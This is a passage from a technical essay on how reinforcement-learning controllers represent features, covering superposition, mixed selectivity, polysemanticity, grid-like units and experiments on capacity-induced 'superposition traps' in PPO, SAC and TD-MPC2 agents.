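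These results suggest that the number of regions depends more on the size of the network than on what the task requires. Cohan and colleagues found further support for this when they trained new networks to imitate finished HalfCheetah policies. The imitators earned similar rewards but crossed far fewer boundaries. Different random starting weights may explain part of the gap, but many of the original boundaries were apparently unnecessary for running well.

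The results of Cohan and colleagues don't contradict the theorem of Dong and colleagues, which concerns the best possible policy for a specially built task. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Cohan and colleagues used, that policy would have 2¹⁰¹ pieces, and no network they trained could come close to that many. A network that can't learn such a jagged policy will have a smooth one whether or not the task is simple. Cohan and colleagues do show that reinforcement learning produced competent walking and running without a large increase in complexity during training.

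A linear region isn't a feature, either. A network can compute almost the same action in two neighbouring regions, in which case the boundary between them has little effect on behaviour. One way to ignore such boundaries is to approximate the whole policy with a few simple rules. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) does this for a task in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The state consists of position and velocity. Three linear functions, each covering one part of the state space, reproduced this strategy, although the fit also indicated that the original network was more nonlinear. Such an approximation describes the network's behaviour but may miss what happens inside it. Woods and colleagues warn that simplified copies perform worse than the original networks and don't necessarily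 reflect how the originals reach decisions.

Some optimal policies are simple enough for a small network to approximate. The double integrator is a standard model of a mass that a force pushes along a line, and its state is the mass's position and velocity. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) computes a model predictive controller for this system and trains a ReLU network to copy it from 650 sampled states. The network has three hidden layers of ten units each. For smooth tasks of this kind, it seems reasonable to infer that a few variables require only a few features, even if the networks that people usually train have many more units than they need.

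### Remembering past observations

This assumes that the network observes the full state. Suppose a pendulum has an angle sensor but no velocity sensor. A single reading can't show which way the rod is moving, so the controller has to store at least one earlier angle. A recurrent network can do this because its hidden state passes from each time step to the next. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the best action under partial observation may depend on the entire history.

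Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, studied how memory uses up a network's dimensions. In the simplest version of their model, the hidden state follows

hₜ = Wₓxₜ + W_h hₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the new input. Unrolling this equation shows that an input from s steps ago contributes W_hˢWₓxₜ₋ₛ to the hidden state. The same reading therefore lies along a different direction at each age, and a direction stands for what the network observed together with when it observed it.

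Their task is to output each input after a delay of τ steps. At any moment, the network must hold the value due now and the τ values due later, so each input variable accounts for τ + 1 features. With d variables, the total is

d(τ + 1).

Tracking two variables over a delay of ten steps involves 22 pairs of feature and age, because each variable has a current value and ten past ones. A 20-unit layer has too few dimensions to give each pair its own perpendicular direction, but a 64-unit layer has enough for delays of up to 31 steps. Sharma and colleagues call it temporal superposition when memory requires more of these directions than the layer has dimensions.

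A simple way to store the pairs without overlap is to give each time step its own block of units. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recurrent network that does this. A new input enters the top block, and at every step the contents of each block move down one block. Two variables at eleven time points would need 22 units. The researchers build this arrangement into the network, so it shows that storage without overlap is possible, but not that training will produce it.

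When the hidden state is too small, the network can keep only some of its inputs. Sharma and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on five sparse inputs of unequal importance. With no delay, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. With delays of one, two and three steps, it kept three, two and one. Remembering an input for only part of the delay doesn't help with the task, so the network held each input for the full delay or dropped it. The number of feature-age pairs, which counts each input once for every age at which it is held, changed much less. It was 5, 6, 6 and 4 at delays of zero, one, two and three steps, and 6 at a delay of five steps, when one input remained. The two dimensions therefore held four to six directions in every case. Shi and colleagues caution that these are selected solutions from very small models.

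The networks did this with the ReLU at the output, which gives zero for a stored value whose direction points away from the readout, so a network can keep values there until they are due. But if several stored values are nonzero at once, they can cancel the value that is due or add up to activity that looks like a different input, so the method works best when inputs are rare in time. In networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU output, Sharma and colleagues found a sharp change between two arrangements. With sparse inputs, the directions spread over about 270 degrees, including directions that point away from the readout. With dense inputs, they stayed within about 90 degrees, and the network behaved much like a fully linear one, in which old inputs fade as they age.

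A linear memory can hold no more independent values than it has units. Joint angles are dense in time, so a narrow recurrent controller is more likely to lose old readings of them than to pack them into superposition. Sharma and colleagues say their assumption of sparsity in time may be a strong one.

Storing several items can also raise the dimension of the activity without superposition. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) examines recurrent networks that hold a sequence of stimuli in memory. Their activity formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and a mathematical analysis showed that this kind of memory relies on higher-dimensional representations. The activity can therefore occupy more dimensions than there are items in memory.

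### Old readings are often predictable

The count d(τ + 1) assumes that each new input is independent of the ones before it, and physical systems rarely behave like that. Consider small, frictionless swings of a pendulum around its lowest point, with no torque. If the swing has angular frequency ω and the readings are Δt apart, three successive angles satisfy

θₜ₋₂ = 2 cos(ωΔt) θₜ₋₁ − θₜ.

The two newest angles determine the one before them, and repeating this step gives all the earlier ones, so eleven readings contain only two independent numbers. A network can store these as an angle and a velocity. With a motor, the network would also need the torques it had applied to reconstruct the earlier angles, but it doesn't need to reconstruct them if the present angle and velocity are enough to choose the next torque.

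Noise makes old readings useful again because averaging over them improves the estimate, but the network doesn't have to store each one. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, keeps one running estimate for each state variable however many readings arrive. It also tracks its own uncertainty, but when the system and the noise levels are known in advance, this follows a schedule that doesn't depend on the readings. For many control tasks, then, d(τ + 1) is an upper limit, and the number of quantities worth remembering stays close to the number of state variables.

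The limit becomes more relevant when the right action depends on past information that the present doesn't reveal. In the key-or-ball task described earlier, the right choice depends on an object that is no longer in view. Similarly, if a pendulum's motor responds to commands ten steps late, the two variables that describe the pendulum's motion are no longer a complete description of the system, because the controller also needs to know which commands haven't taken effect yet. Counting those commands as extra state variables could preserve the inference from few variables to few features, but the task would then have more variables.

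### When part of the state is enough

A task can also require fewer features than the system has state variables. Dong and colleagues note in a footnote that some coordinates of the state may behave in an arbitrarily complicated way while the reward depends only on the others. For example, a cart that has to stop at a line might carry a freely spinning fan that doesn't affect its motion. The fan's angle and speed are part of the state, but the policy can work without using either. Traces of them may still remain in the hidden layer after training, because random initial weights mix all the inputs and training on the reward only weakly removes traces that don't hurt performance. Image content unrelated to the task can persist for the same reason.

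The variables that do matter may also move together. A runner's legs follow a coordinated gait, so the runner reaches only a small part of the combinations its joints allow. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) derives an upper bound on the dimension of the set of states a policy can reach, and reports that the bound held in experiments. The theory replaces the policy network with a linearized version. Its rewards matched those of an ordinary network throughout training only at widths above about 32,000 units, so the theory may not describe a policy with 64 units. Even a low-dimensional set of states can curve through many dimensions of a hidden layer, as the single angle did in the layer of 20 units.

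## Why single units mix variables even when a layer has room to spare

Suppose the first two inferences hold for some controller, so its policy represents a handful of features along perpendicular directions. A researcher who plots each of its 64 units against angle and velocity may still find that nearly every unit responds to both, because perpendicular directions need not line up with individual units, as the rotated pair in the first section showed. The third inference therefore also requires something that ties features to units.

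### What ties a feature to a unit

In a purely linear network, nothing pushes individual units to line up with features. Let a layer's activity be h = Wf and let the next layer compute Vh. For any rotation R, replacing W with RW and V with VRᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity. All these networks have the same output error, so whether a unit lines up with a feature depends on the starting weights. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) notes this freedom and cites the privileged basis, described earlier, as a possible reason to expect closer alignment in nonlinear networks.

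How strongly a nonlinearity favours alignment depends on its shape and on the layer's width. Tanh, a common choice in control networks, squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, but it is close to linear for small inputs and turns 0.3 into 0.291. A layer whose units stay in that range can rotate its features almost freely. ReLU erased part of the rotated code in the earlier two-unit example, but spare units prevent this loss. For any number u,

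u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u),

so two units carry u exactly. If u and w are two perpendicular mixtures of angle and velocity, four units carry both, and the next layer can recover angle and velocity with a weighted sum. Each of the four units responds to both variables. Extra width makes room for one unit per variable, but it also removes one of the pressures that would put the variables there.

The pressure to separate features is weaker still when they are rare, because rare features seldom disturb each other when they share a unit. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that gradient noise or explicit regularization may then outweigh this pressure. It describes informal tests on small one-layer networks trained on toy tasks, such as taking the absolute value of each number in a sparse list. Many got stuck at a low but nonzero loss. Much wider networks consistently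 reached zero loss, but their solutions were still polysemantic, even though monosemantic ones would have worked equally well. These results are consistent with the finding of Jermyn and colleagues that networks with equal loss can differ greatly in how many monosemantic units they have.

An L1 penalty on activity, which adds up absolute values, can align features more closely with single units. For a feature direction of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the direction lies on one unit and 8 if it is spread evenly over 64 units. A squared penalty is 1 in both cases. Jermyn and colleagues compared L1 penalties of different strengths on their compressed-feature task. Strong penalties hurt performance, and weak ones left more polysemantic solutions. Starting the hidden units with negative biases matched the monosemanticity of the best L1 run and gave a lower loss. The L1 penalty changes which solutions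 have low loss, while the initial biases only change which solution training reaches. Reinforcement learning objectives don't usually include an L1 penalty on activity, so most controllers lack this pressure to align features with units.

### Two features that start on the same unit

Pushing each feature onto a single unit can still leave two features on the same unit. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe how this can happen by chance, even in a layer with at least as many units as features, and call it incidental polysemanticity.

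Their toy model, laid out in a preliminary report titled *Incidental polysemanticity*, resembles the copying network of Elhage and colleagues with an L1 penalty added. Each input activates one feature. With d features in m units, training reduces

Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights of feature i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term counts only positive overlaps, since the ReLU at the output hides negative ones when a single feature is active.

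Without the overlap term, a weight grows if its absolute value exceeds λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) and shrinks if it falls below. This threshold rises as the direction approaches length 1, so more weights fall below it until only one is left. The feature ends up on the unit that had the largest weight at random initialization.

Two features have the same favourite unit with probability 1/m, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is d(d − 1)/(2m). In half of them the two weights have the same sign. The overlap is then positive, and training pushes the feature with the smaller weight off the unit. In the other half the signs are opposite, the ReLU hides the interference, and both features stay. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about

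d(d − 1)/(4m).

Lecomte and colleagues checked this with 256 features in layers of 256 to 4,096 units, and their results fit both the trend and the factor of one quarter well. The formula gives about 64 polysemantic units for the smallest layer and about 4 for the largest.

Four features in 64 units form 6 pairs, with 0.09 expected collisions, of which 0.05 persist, so only about one trained network in twenty would contain a polysemantic unit of this kind. Fifty features in the same layer form 1,225 pairs, with 19 expected collisions, of which between nine and ten persist, even though 14 dimensions remain unused. (Three features on one unit count as three pairs, so the number of affected units is a little lower.) Reducing the expected number of persistent collisions below one would take more than 600 units, because the required width grows with the square of the number of features. Chance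 collisions therefore hardly matter if a pendulum policy really has as few features as state variables, but they matter a good deal if it has 50.

The calculation applies only partly to controllers. In the toy model, two features are never active together, so a persistent collision doesn't increase the loss. Angle and velocity are dense, so if one unit encoded them with opposite signs, they would often cancel, and a policy that needed both would output bad torques throughout the episode. Training should break up such collisions. Lasting collisions are more likely to involve rare events, such as stumbles and joint-limit contacts.

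The formula also needs something that pushes each feature onto a single unit. Lecomte and colleagues show that noise in the units can take the place of the penalty, and Shi and colleagues, in their survey, describe the mechanism as established in stylized settings and also observed in trained models. Without any such pressure the situation is different. At the start of training, every first-layer unit of a pendulum policy receives the sum

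a cos θ + b sin θ + c·velocity

with random a, b and c, plus an offset. Each unit therefore responds to everything in the observation, and it will continue to do so unless training happens to drive some of the weights close to zero. The figure of 0.05 counts exceptions in a layer that is otherwise aligned. It would be a mistake to read it as the expected number of mixed units in an ordinary pendulum policy, which could be all 64.

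Some of this mixing is only apparent. The first two terms combine into r cos(θ − φ), so a unit that mixes cosine and sine responds to a single variable, the angle, and is most active when θ = φ. Only the third term makes the unit mix angle with velocity.

### Mixing that the control law needs

The mixing described so far is accidental and harmless, but mixing can also be the computation itself. Neuroscientists had earlier found mixing in the prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to combinations of stimuli, rules and actions, and they call it mixed selectivity. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) distinguish a linear form, in which a neuron responds to a weighted sum of variables, from a nonlinear form, in which its response to a combination can't be predicted from its responses to each variable alone.

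Their central argument for the nonlinear form works for a pendulum. Suppose the controller should brake when the rod is moving away from upright and coast when it is moving back. Write the rod's side as +1 for right and −1 for left, and its direction of motion in the same way, so that the controller brakes when the two signs agree. One unit for side and one for direction place the four cases at the corners of a square, with "brake" on one diagonal and "coast" on the other. No straight line separates the diagonals, so the next layer can't make the decision by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Now add a third unit,

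ReLU(side + direction),

which is 2 when both signs are positive and otherwise 0. Twice this unit, minus side, minus direction, minus 1, equals +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. With one mixed unit, a linear readout can make the decision. The new unit lifts the four points out of their plane, and a linear readout can then implement any other way of sorting the four cases into two groups as well.

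The difference grows as each variable takes more values. Two variables with k values each give k² conditions. Fusi and colleagues show that neurons tuned to one variable each can span at most 2k − 1 dimensions, including one for a constant offset, while neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity can span all k². For the 10-by-10 grid of angles and velocities used earlier, the limits are 19 and 100 dimensions. A linear readout from those 19 dimensions can only produce a function of angle plus a function of velocity. A layer of 64 mixed units can't span all 100 dimensions, but it can represent many interactions between angle and velocity.

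Recordings from monkeys fit this account. In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember a sequence of two objects for one of two kinds of test, giving 24 combinations of objects and test. The activity of 237 prefrontal neurons, resampled to estimate the activity of a larger population, reached the maximum of 24 dimensions. Simulated neurons that each encoded one variable gave fewer than 8. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes. Other recordings are less clear-cut. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, while *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* finds distinct types of neurons in only a few regions, all primary sensory areas.

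Units in artificial networks also mix variables. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* examined a recurrent network trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. About 21.6 per cent of its units responded to both the cue and the stimulus. The task required some interaction between the two, because the network had to act on one property of the stimulus and ignore the other.

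Unlike a monkey's prefrontal cortex, a pendulum controller has only one job. Fusi and colleagues say that simple tasks produce low-dimensional activity no matter how many neurons one records, because the dimension can't exceed the number of distinct conditions. They count two values of a continuous variable as distinct conditions only if the neural responses to them are distinguishable. In their example, a monkey reaches towards 27 targets in different directions. If any three neighbouring directions evoke about the same response, the maximum is about nine dimensions. Counting the bumps of the previous section this way is also less arbitrary, because the count depends on how finely the layer's activity distinguishes angles rather than on how finely someone chose to divide the circle.

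High dimension can even be a disadvantage. Fusi and colleagues describe a listener who must learn to decide which of two sounds is louder from only a few noisy examples. Reducing the two loudness values to their difference discards irrelevant variation and makes the decision more reliable. The balancing rule −(10 × angle + 2 × velocity) similarly reduces a pendulum's angle and velocity to one number. A unit that stores the bracketed sum has linear mixed selectivity, and it mixes the variables because the torque depends only on that sum.

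Swing-up requires the nonlinear kind. A torque in the direction of motion adds energy to the rod, so a simple rule multiplies the missing energy by the angular velocity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a natural way for a ReLU layer to multiply two numbers x and y. It approximates the two squares in

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with straight pieces and subtracts one from the other. Some units then respond when x + y is large and others when x − y is large. No unit responds to x alone or y alone, although there are only two variables and the layer has no shortage of space.

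### Whether to call such a unit polysemantic

A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated features, while mixed selectivity only requires a unit to respond to several variables. Some papers treat the terms as synonyms. Black and colleagues remark in a footnote that neuroscientists call polysemanticity mixed selectivity, and Lecomte and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably in their paper's subtitle. According to Scherlis and colleagues, one can confidently call a unit polysemantic if the features it combines are statistically independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. A pendulum's angle and velocity don't meet that standard, because velocity is the rate at which the angle changes.

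A unit that fails this standard may still track a single variable, since the standard only identifies clear cases. A reader's comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks a system's entropy. Activation along it rises when the system warms up and also when two separated gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction must be polysemantic. A unit that tracked a pendulum's total energy would look just as odd to someone plotting it against angle and velocity, because it would be active both when the rod is high and nearly still and when it is low and moving fast.

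A better test is how later layers use a unit's activity. If the unit storing 10 × angle + 2 × velocity affects the torque in the same way whichever variable caused its activity, it represents one quantity, and "polysemantic" is the wrong word. If a unit responds both to a stumble and to an approaching wall, and later layers use other units to distinguish the two before acting, it carries two features. Applying the test requires intervening on the network as well as plotting unit activity. Some cases will be intermediate, such as the units in the multiplication example, whose meaning depends on the units they are paired with.

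On this reading, the third inference can hold for features but not for state variables. A balancing policy might give its one feature its own unit, yet have no unit that represents angle alone.

Linear mixing is easier to undo than superposition. A researcher who knows the features can find their perpendicular directions by regression, then rotate the activity so that each coordinate holds one feature. No rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point about research on disentangled representations, which aims to give each factor its own coordinate. That research almost always assumes few factors, so it addresses the easier problem. A control network may well pose the easier problem too, if its features lie along fixed directions.

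### Networks that track a position

Path integration is a good test of these ideas because the task has exactly two variables and many groups have trained networks on it. An animal or network that integrates its path tracks its position by adding up its own movements. The network receives velocity and must report its position in a flat arena.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks on this task, and Banino and colleagues did related work the same year. Such networks have a hundred or more units for two coordinates. Cueva and Wei describe units that resemble cells in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. Border units respond near the walls, band-like units respond along parallel stripes, and grid-like units respond at many places that form a regular lattice over the arena. If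 spare width led to one unit per variable, some units should instead encode the x coordinate and others the y coordinate.

A textbook formula for an ideal hexagonal grid shows how thoroughly such a unit mixes the coordinates. Its activity at position r = (x, y) follows

cos(k₁·r) + cos(k₂·r) + cos(k₃·r),

where the three vectors have equal length and point 60 degrees apart. Each term alone is a pattern of stripes, and the sum peaks where the stripes cross. The unit's activity doesn't reveal either coordinate. Even a peak only narrows the position down to the lattice points, and a readout needs several units with different grids to find out which one is right.

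Brains also use many more units than a two-dimensional position needs. Rats have tens of thousands of grid cells, according to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about these cells. The review also corrects the common explanation that grid cells are the most efficient code for position, since cells that respond at several random places are more efficient. It argues that grid cells are the most efficient code that also supports path integration, where the network must compute the next code from the present one and a movement. If that is right, the operation that the network performs on the two-dimensional position determines what the units look like, rather than the position itself.

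Whether grid-like units appear in a trained network also depends on the researchers' design choices, as Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2022. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) varied two such choices, both training settings, in a path-integration network built on an LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer. Hexagonal grids appeared only with a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step. Square grids started to appear at a higher learning rate and became pervasive when clipping was also removed. The same study found grid-like units in a memoryless network that navigates by vision, so path integration isn't the only task that produces them.

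Constraining the geometry of the code also matters. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity input so that a small step in any direction of the arena moves the network's activity by a proportional amount. This rescaling was crucial for hexagonal patterns in its experiments on linear and nonlinear recurrent networks.

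These results count against the third inference in two ways. Cueva and Wei's networks didn't develop one unit per variable, even with two variables and ample width, and changing the learning rate can turn the pattern that did emerge from hexagons to squares. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* warns that any signal in a trained network may come from the architecture, the training or the regularization, and that testing all of these is often hard. Likewise, finding a clean velocity unit in a controller trained with one set of hyperparameters gives little reason to expect one in a controller trained with another set.

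### When units do line up with variables

Under some conditions, giving each variable its own unit uses the least energy. Whittington and colleagues derived this alignment of units with variables from two constraints, that activity can't be negative and that it uses energy. Dorrell and colleagues added that the outcome depends on which combinations of the variables' values occur.

Suppose two units store two variables, a and b, each with mean zero and ranging from −1 to 1. A unit's activity can't be negative, and its energy use is its average squared activity. The aligned code stores a + 1 and b + 1, where 1 is the smallest offset that keeps activity from going negative. The mixed code stores (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, each plus the smallest offset that does the same. A unit's energy use equals its variance plus the square of its offset. Rotation doesn't change the total variance, so any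 difference in energy use between the two codes comes from their offsets.

| Combinations of a and b that occur | Squared offsets, aligned code | Squared offsets, mixed code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full square, including all four corners | 2 | 4 |
| Disc of radius 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond, with \|a\| + \|b\| at most 1 | 2 | 1 |

When both variables can be extreme at once, as on the square, a mixed code needs larger offsets than an aligned one. On the disc the two codes need equal offsets, and on the diamond the mixed code needs smaller ones. Correlation doesn't affect this comparison. The variables can be uncorrelated on the diamond and strongly correlated on the square, as long as every corner of the square occurs occasionally.

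Two robot arms that work independently will sometimes reach their extreme positions together, so their pairs of angles roughly fill a square. By this calculation, the two angles should get separate units. For a pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks, the energy argument gives no reason to expect separate units for angle and velocity. In a small frictionless swing, the rod moves fastest at the bottom and stops momentarily at either end, so angle and velocity, scaled to the same range, trace a circle. Swings of different sizes fill the disc. Angle and velocity can't both be at their maximum, because that would take more energy than the largest swing has.

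Ordinary controllers often don't meet the other conditions either. Tanh units can be negative and need no offset, and many training runs don't penalize activity. The calculation also assumes that each unit is a linear function of the variables plus an offset, but a ReLU layer with spare units doesn't have to work that way. With four units, it can store ReLU(a), ReLU(−a), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b). If a and b are independent and evenly spread over the square, the total activity penalty is then 0.67, compared with 2.67 for the aligned code with offsets. But splitting the two mixtures in the same way also gives exactly 0.67, and reading a and b back takes weights of the same total squared size. Two extra units are therefore enough to remove the advantage that alignment had on the square.

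## Experiments that change how much capacity a learning agent has

A control network's own actions help determine how often its features occur together, whereas in a toy model the experimenter decides this. Shi, Han and colleagues study what happens when such a network has too few dimensions for its features in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (preprint, September 2026). An agent can then settle on the worse of two options because its representation has adapted to that option. Their experiments vary the number of dimensions while holding the number of trainable parameters fixed, so they test the second inference more directly than most work on trained agents.

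### Three features in two dimensions

Each episode of their simplest task has two steps. The policy picks one of two branches, S or E, and the environment then activates two of three features. On S, it activates either features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability, so features 1 and 2 never occur together. On E, it activates either features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2, so features 2 and 3 never occur together. The feature values are random, with mean 0 and variance 1.

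An encoder stores each active value along a direction of length 1 in a two-dimensional layer. The controller has to output those values and reads each one along the direction that stores it, as in the toy model but without the ReLU. The reward is a fixed base amount for the branch minus the squared errors on the two active features.

Suppose the base reward is 0 on S and 0.5 on E, and the layer has no noise. An agent that always picks S loses nothing by putting features 1 and 2 on the same line, with feature 3 perpendicular to them, and every optimal code for S has this form. If the agent now tries E, features 1 and 3 cause no error when active together. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the layer holds only their sum, and the controller outputs that sum for both. Each output is wrong by the value of the other feature, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. This happens in half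 the episodes on E, so the average error is 1 and E earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

| Code adapted to | Return on S | Return on E |
|---|---:|---:|
| S | 0 | −0.5 |
| E | −1 | 0.5 |

An agent that tries E with the code for S will correctly find that E earns less and go back to S. But if it always chose E and let the code adapt, it would earn 0.5 with the same two dimensions. Shi, Han and colleagues call this a self-confirming superposition trap.

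Occasional visits to E may not break the trap, because training weights each error by how often it occurs. As long as the agent chooses E in less than about 38 per cent of episodes, the best code is still exactly the one for S. Between 38 and 62 per cent, the best code gradually changes into the one for E. For a base advantage of 0.5, the formulas give a tipping point of about 44 per cent, and a policy drifts towards S if it starts below that point and towards E if it starts above. This calculation assumes that the code adapts fully after every small change in the policy.

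Separate reading weights, which can undo some kinds of overlap, don't help enough here because features 1 and 2 lie on the same line. If the layer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, an independently trained linear controller reduces the average interference penalty from 1 to about 0.84, and E still earns 0.34 less than S.

A nonlinear controller can do better by using the fact that when nothing is stored along feature 3's direction, features 1 and 2 must both be active. The best guess for each is then half their sum, which halves the error and, without noise, brings E level with S. Shi, Han and colleagues froze a code for S, added a little noise and trained a controller with two hidden layers on data in which E made up 10 per cent of episodes. E's deficit shrank from 0.50 to 0.08. Training on equal amounts of both branches turned the deficit into an advantage of 0.01. At a base advantage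 of 0.25, E still looked worse after balanced training. The damage therefore comes partly from the code and partly from how the controller reads it.

### When a trap is possible

For d features in m dimensions, Shi, Han and colleagues prove that some version of this task has a trap if and only if

d > m ≥ 2.

If d is no larger than m, giving the features perpendicular directions removes all interference on both branches, whatever the policy does. If m is 1, every pair of features overlaps completely under every code, so no code can reduce interference on one branch by increasing it on the other.

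In the three-feature task, the branches differ both in how often each feature appears and in which features appear together. With at least four features, a difference in which features appear together is enough to change whether E or S earns more. Shi, Han and colleagues tested this with pairs of datasets for four features in two dimensions. Each dataset had 4,000 observations, every feature was active in exactly 2,000 of them, and the active values were the same. Only the pairings differed, because 40 per cent of observations came from E in the first dataset and 60 per cent in the second. E earned about 0.50 less than S with the codes fitted to the first dataset, and 1.50 more with the codes fitted to the second.

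The simplest toy models use thresholds on how often a single feature is active, but predicting this outcome also requires knowing which features tend to be active together under the policy. Suppose a walking robot avoids stairs and so rarely has a foot on an edge while its body leans forward. In a crowded layer, the features for these two conditions could share a direction and cause almost no error until the robot tried the stairs. The errors there would then make stairs look like a bad choice.

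### PPO agents with two or 64 dimensions

The theory assumes linear encoders and idealized learning. Shi, Han and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, which learned from rewards alone. The encoder had 64 nonlinear units, followed by a fixed projection that passed either 2 or 64 dimensions to the controller. The projection had no trainable weights, so both versions had the same number of parameters. The task again had three relevant features and five irrelevant inputs. E had a base advantage of 0.15, and the policy had to choose each branch at least 5 per cent of the time.

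| Dimensions | Initial probability of E | Runs that ended favouring E | Mean return |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.095 | 4 of 100 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 100 of 100 | −0.12 |
| 64 | 0.095 | 100 of 100 | −0.03 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 100 of 100 | −0.03 |

With two dimensions, agents that started out preferring S developed interference between features 1 and 2, while those that started out preferring E developed it between features 2 and 3. Interference therefore depended on early behaviour even when the architecture and task were the same. With 64 dimensions, interference was small and the starting preference no longer mattered. Lack of capacity also reduced performance, since even the two-dimensional agents that chose the better branch earned 0.09 less than the 64-dimensional ones.

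The jump from 2 to 64 dimensions skips the theorem's boundary of three dimensions for three features. In a simpler version of the experiment with three dimensions, none of 11,700 runs fell into the trap.

Having more features than dimensions doesn't make a trap likely. In another set of 140 PPO runs, the tasks had 16, 32 or 64 features and the representations had between 8 and 64 dimensions. Only four runs, all with 16 features in 8 dimensions, ended with E apparently earning less than S, and one of those differences was within measurement error. No run with 32 features in 8 dimensions ended that way, although those layers were more crowded. Adding dimensions still raised the return in every matched comparison within a task.

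A longer task has four stages. At each stage, the agent can choose S to try to exit for an immediate reward, or E to try to advance towards a larger final reward. Large control errors make an attempt likely to fail, which uses up time. Mean return was 0.61 for agents with two dimensions and 1.67 for those with 64. Advancing from the first stage earned less than exiting in all 60 runs with two dimensions, and more in all 60 runs with 64. The two-dimensional agents ended up with the same low return whether they initially chose E 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence that capacity matters in the longer task, but they don't show two self-sustaining outcomes like those in the two-step task.

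Results on the longer task also show that better control doesn't always require new feature directions. Shi, Han and colleagues took two-dimensional agents that had practised advancing and temporarily let some of them start episodes at later stages. Once every agent was starting at the first stage again, the agents that had been given later starts earned 1.23 on average, compared with 0.47 for the others. When the encoder was frozen throughout, the same treatment raised the return from −0.33 to 1.07, so that gain must have come from the rest of the network.

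In these constructed tasks, making the network wide enough removes the interference, as expected from the second inference. The width needed depends on how many features the task requires.

### Overlap penalties on standard control tasks

The effect of capacity is less clear on tasks that the researchers didn't design. In DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With a bonus for exploration, mean success was 1 per cent with a 4-dimensional representation, 26 per cent with 16 dimensions, 15 per cent with 64 and 11 per cent with 128. Each average covers only three runs, and at 64 dimensions success ranged from 0 to 27.5 per cent across runs. The agent did badly with 4 dimensions, but increasing the size beyond 16 did not reliably help.

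Shi, Han and colleagues then tried to reduce overlap in two tasks from DMControl, a collection of simulated control problems. In Finger-turn-hard, a robotic finger turns a spinner towards a target, and in Hopper-hop, a one-legged robot hops forward. They used two algorithms, SAC and TD-MPC2, and gave both state measurements rather than images. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model of the environment.

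The true features of these agents are unknown, so the penalty uses the observation's coordinates instead. It is computed by nudging each coordinate slightly up and down and measuring how the hidden activity changes. It penalizes pairs of coordinates that change the hidden activity in similar directions. The table gives mean returns over three training runs.

| Algorithm | Penalty strength | Finger-turn-hard | Hopper-hop |
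|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TD-MPC2 | none | 694.9 | 97.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.003 | 759.0 | 108.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.03 | 814.8 | 60.2 |
| SAC | none | 211.3 | 22.3 |
| SAC | 0.003 | 189.7 | 18.1 |
| SAC | 0.03 | 197.2 | 21.3 |

The weak penalty improved TD-MPC2 in all six combinations of task and training run. The strong penalty helped it on Finger-turn-hard and hurt it on Hopper-hop. For SAC, both penalties lowered average performance on both tasks, but the runs varied so much that these differences mean little.

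Their headline comparison looks more favourable because it re-evaluates only the best of the three runs for each method. In that comparison, the weak penalty raised SAC's return on Hopper-hop from 39.9 to 51.4, but the gain disappears in the average over all runs. Even among the best runs, the strong penalty cut returns on Hopper-hop from 177.1 to 103.0 for TD-MPC2 and from 39.9 to 32.6 for SAC.

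Shi, Han and colleagues say that the gains on public tasks do not isolate superposition as their cause. The penalty would also count some useful summaries as overlap. For example, a balancing controller that stores only 10 × angle + 2 × velocity responds to both variables along a single direction. SAC's hidden layers also have 256 units, which is more than enough to represent a short list of state measurements separately. If the penalty helps such a network, it may do so by changing how training proceeds.

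### Low feature rank in wide layers

The two-dimensional PPO agents had a layer of 64 units for three features, but the projection made most of that capacity unusable. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without a projection.

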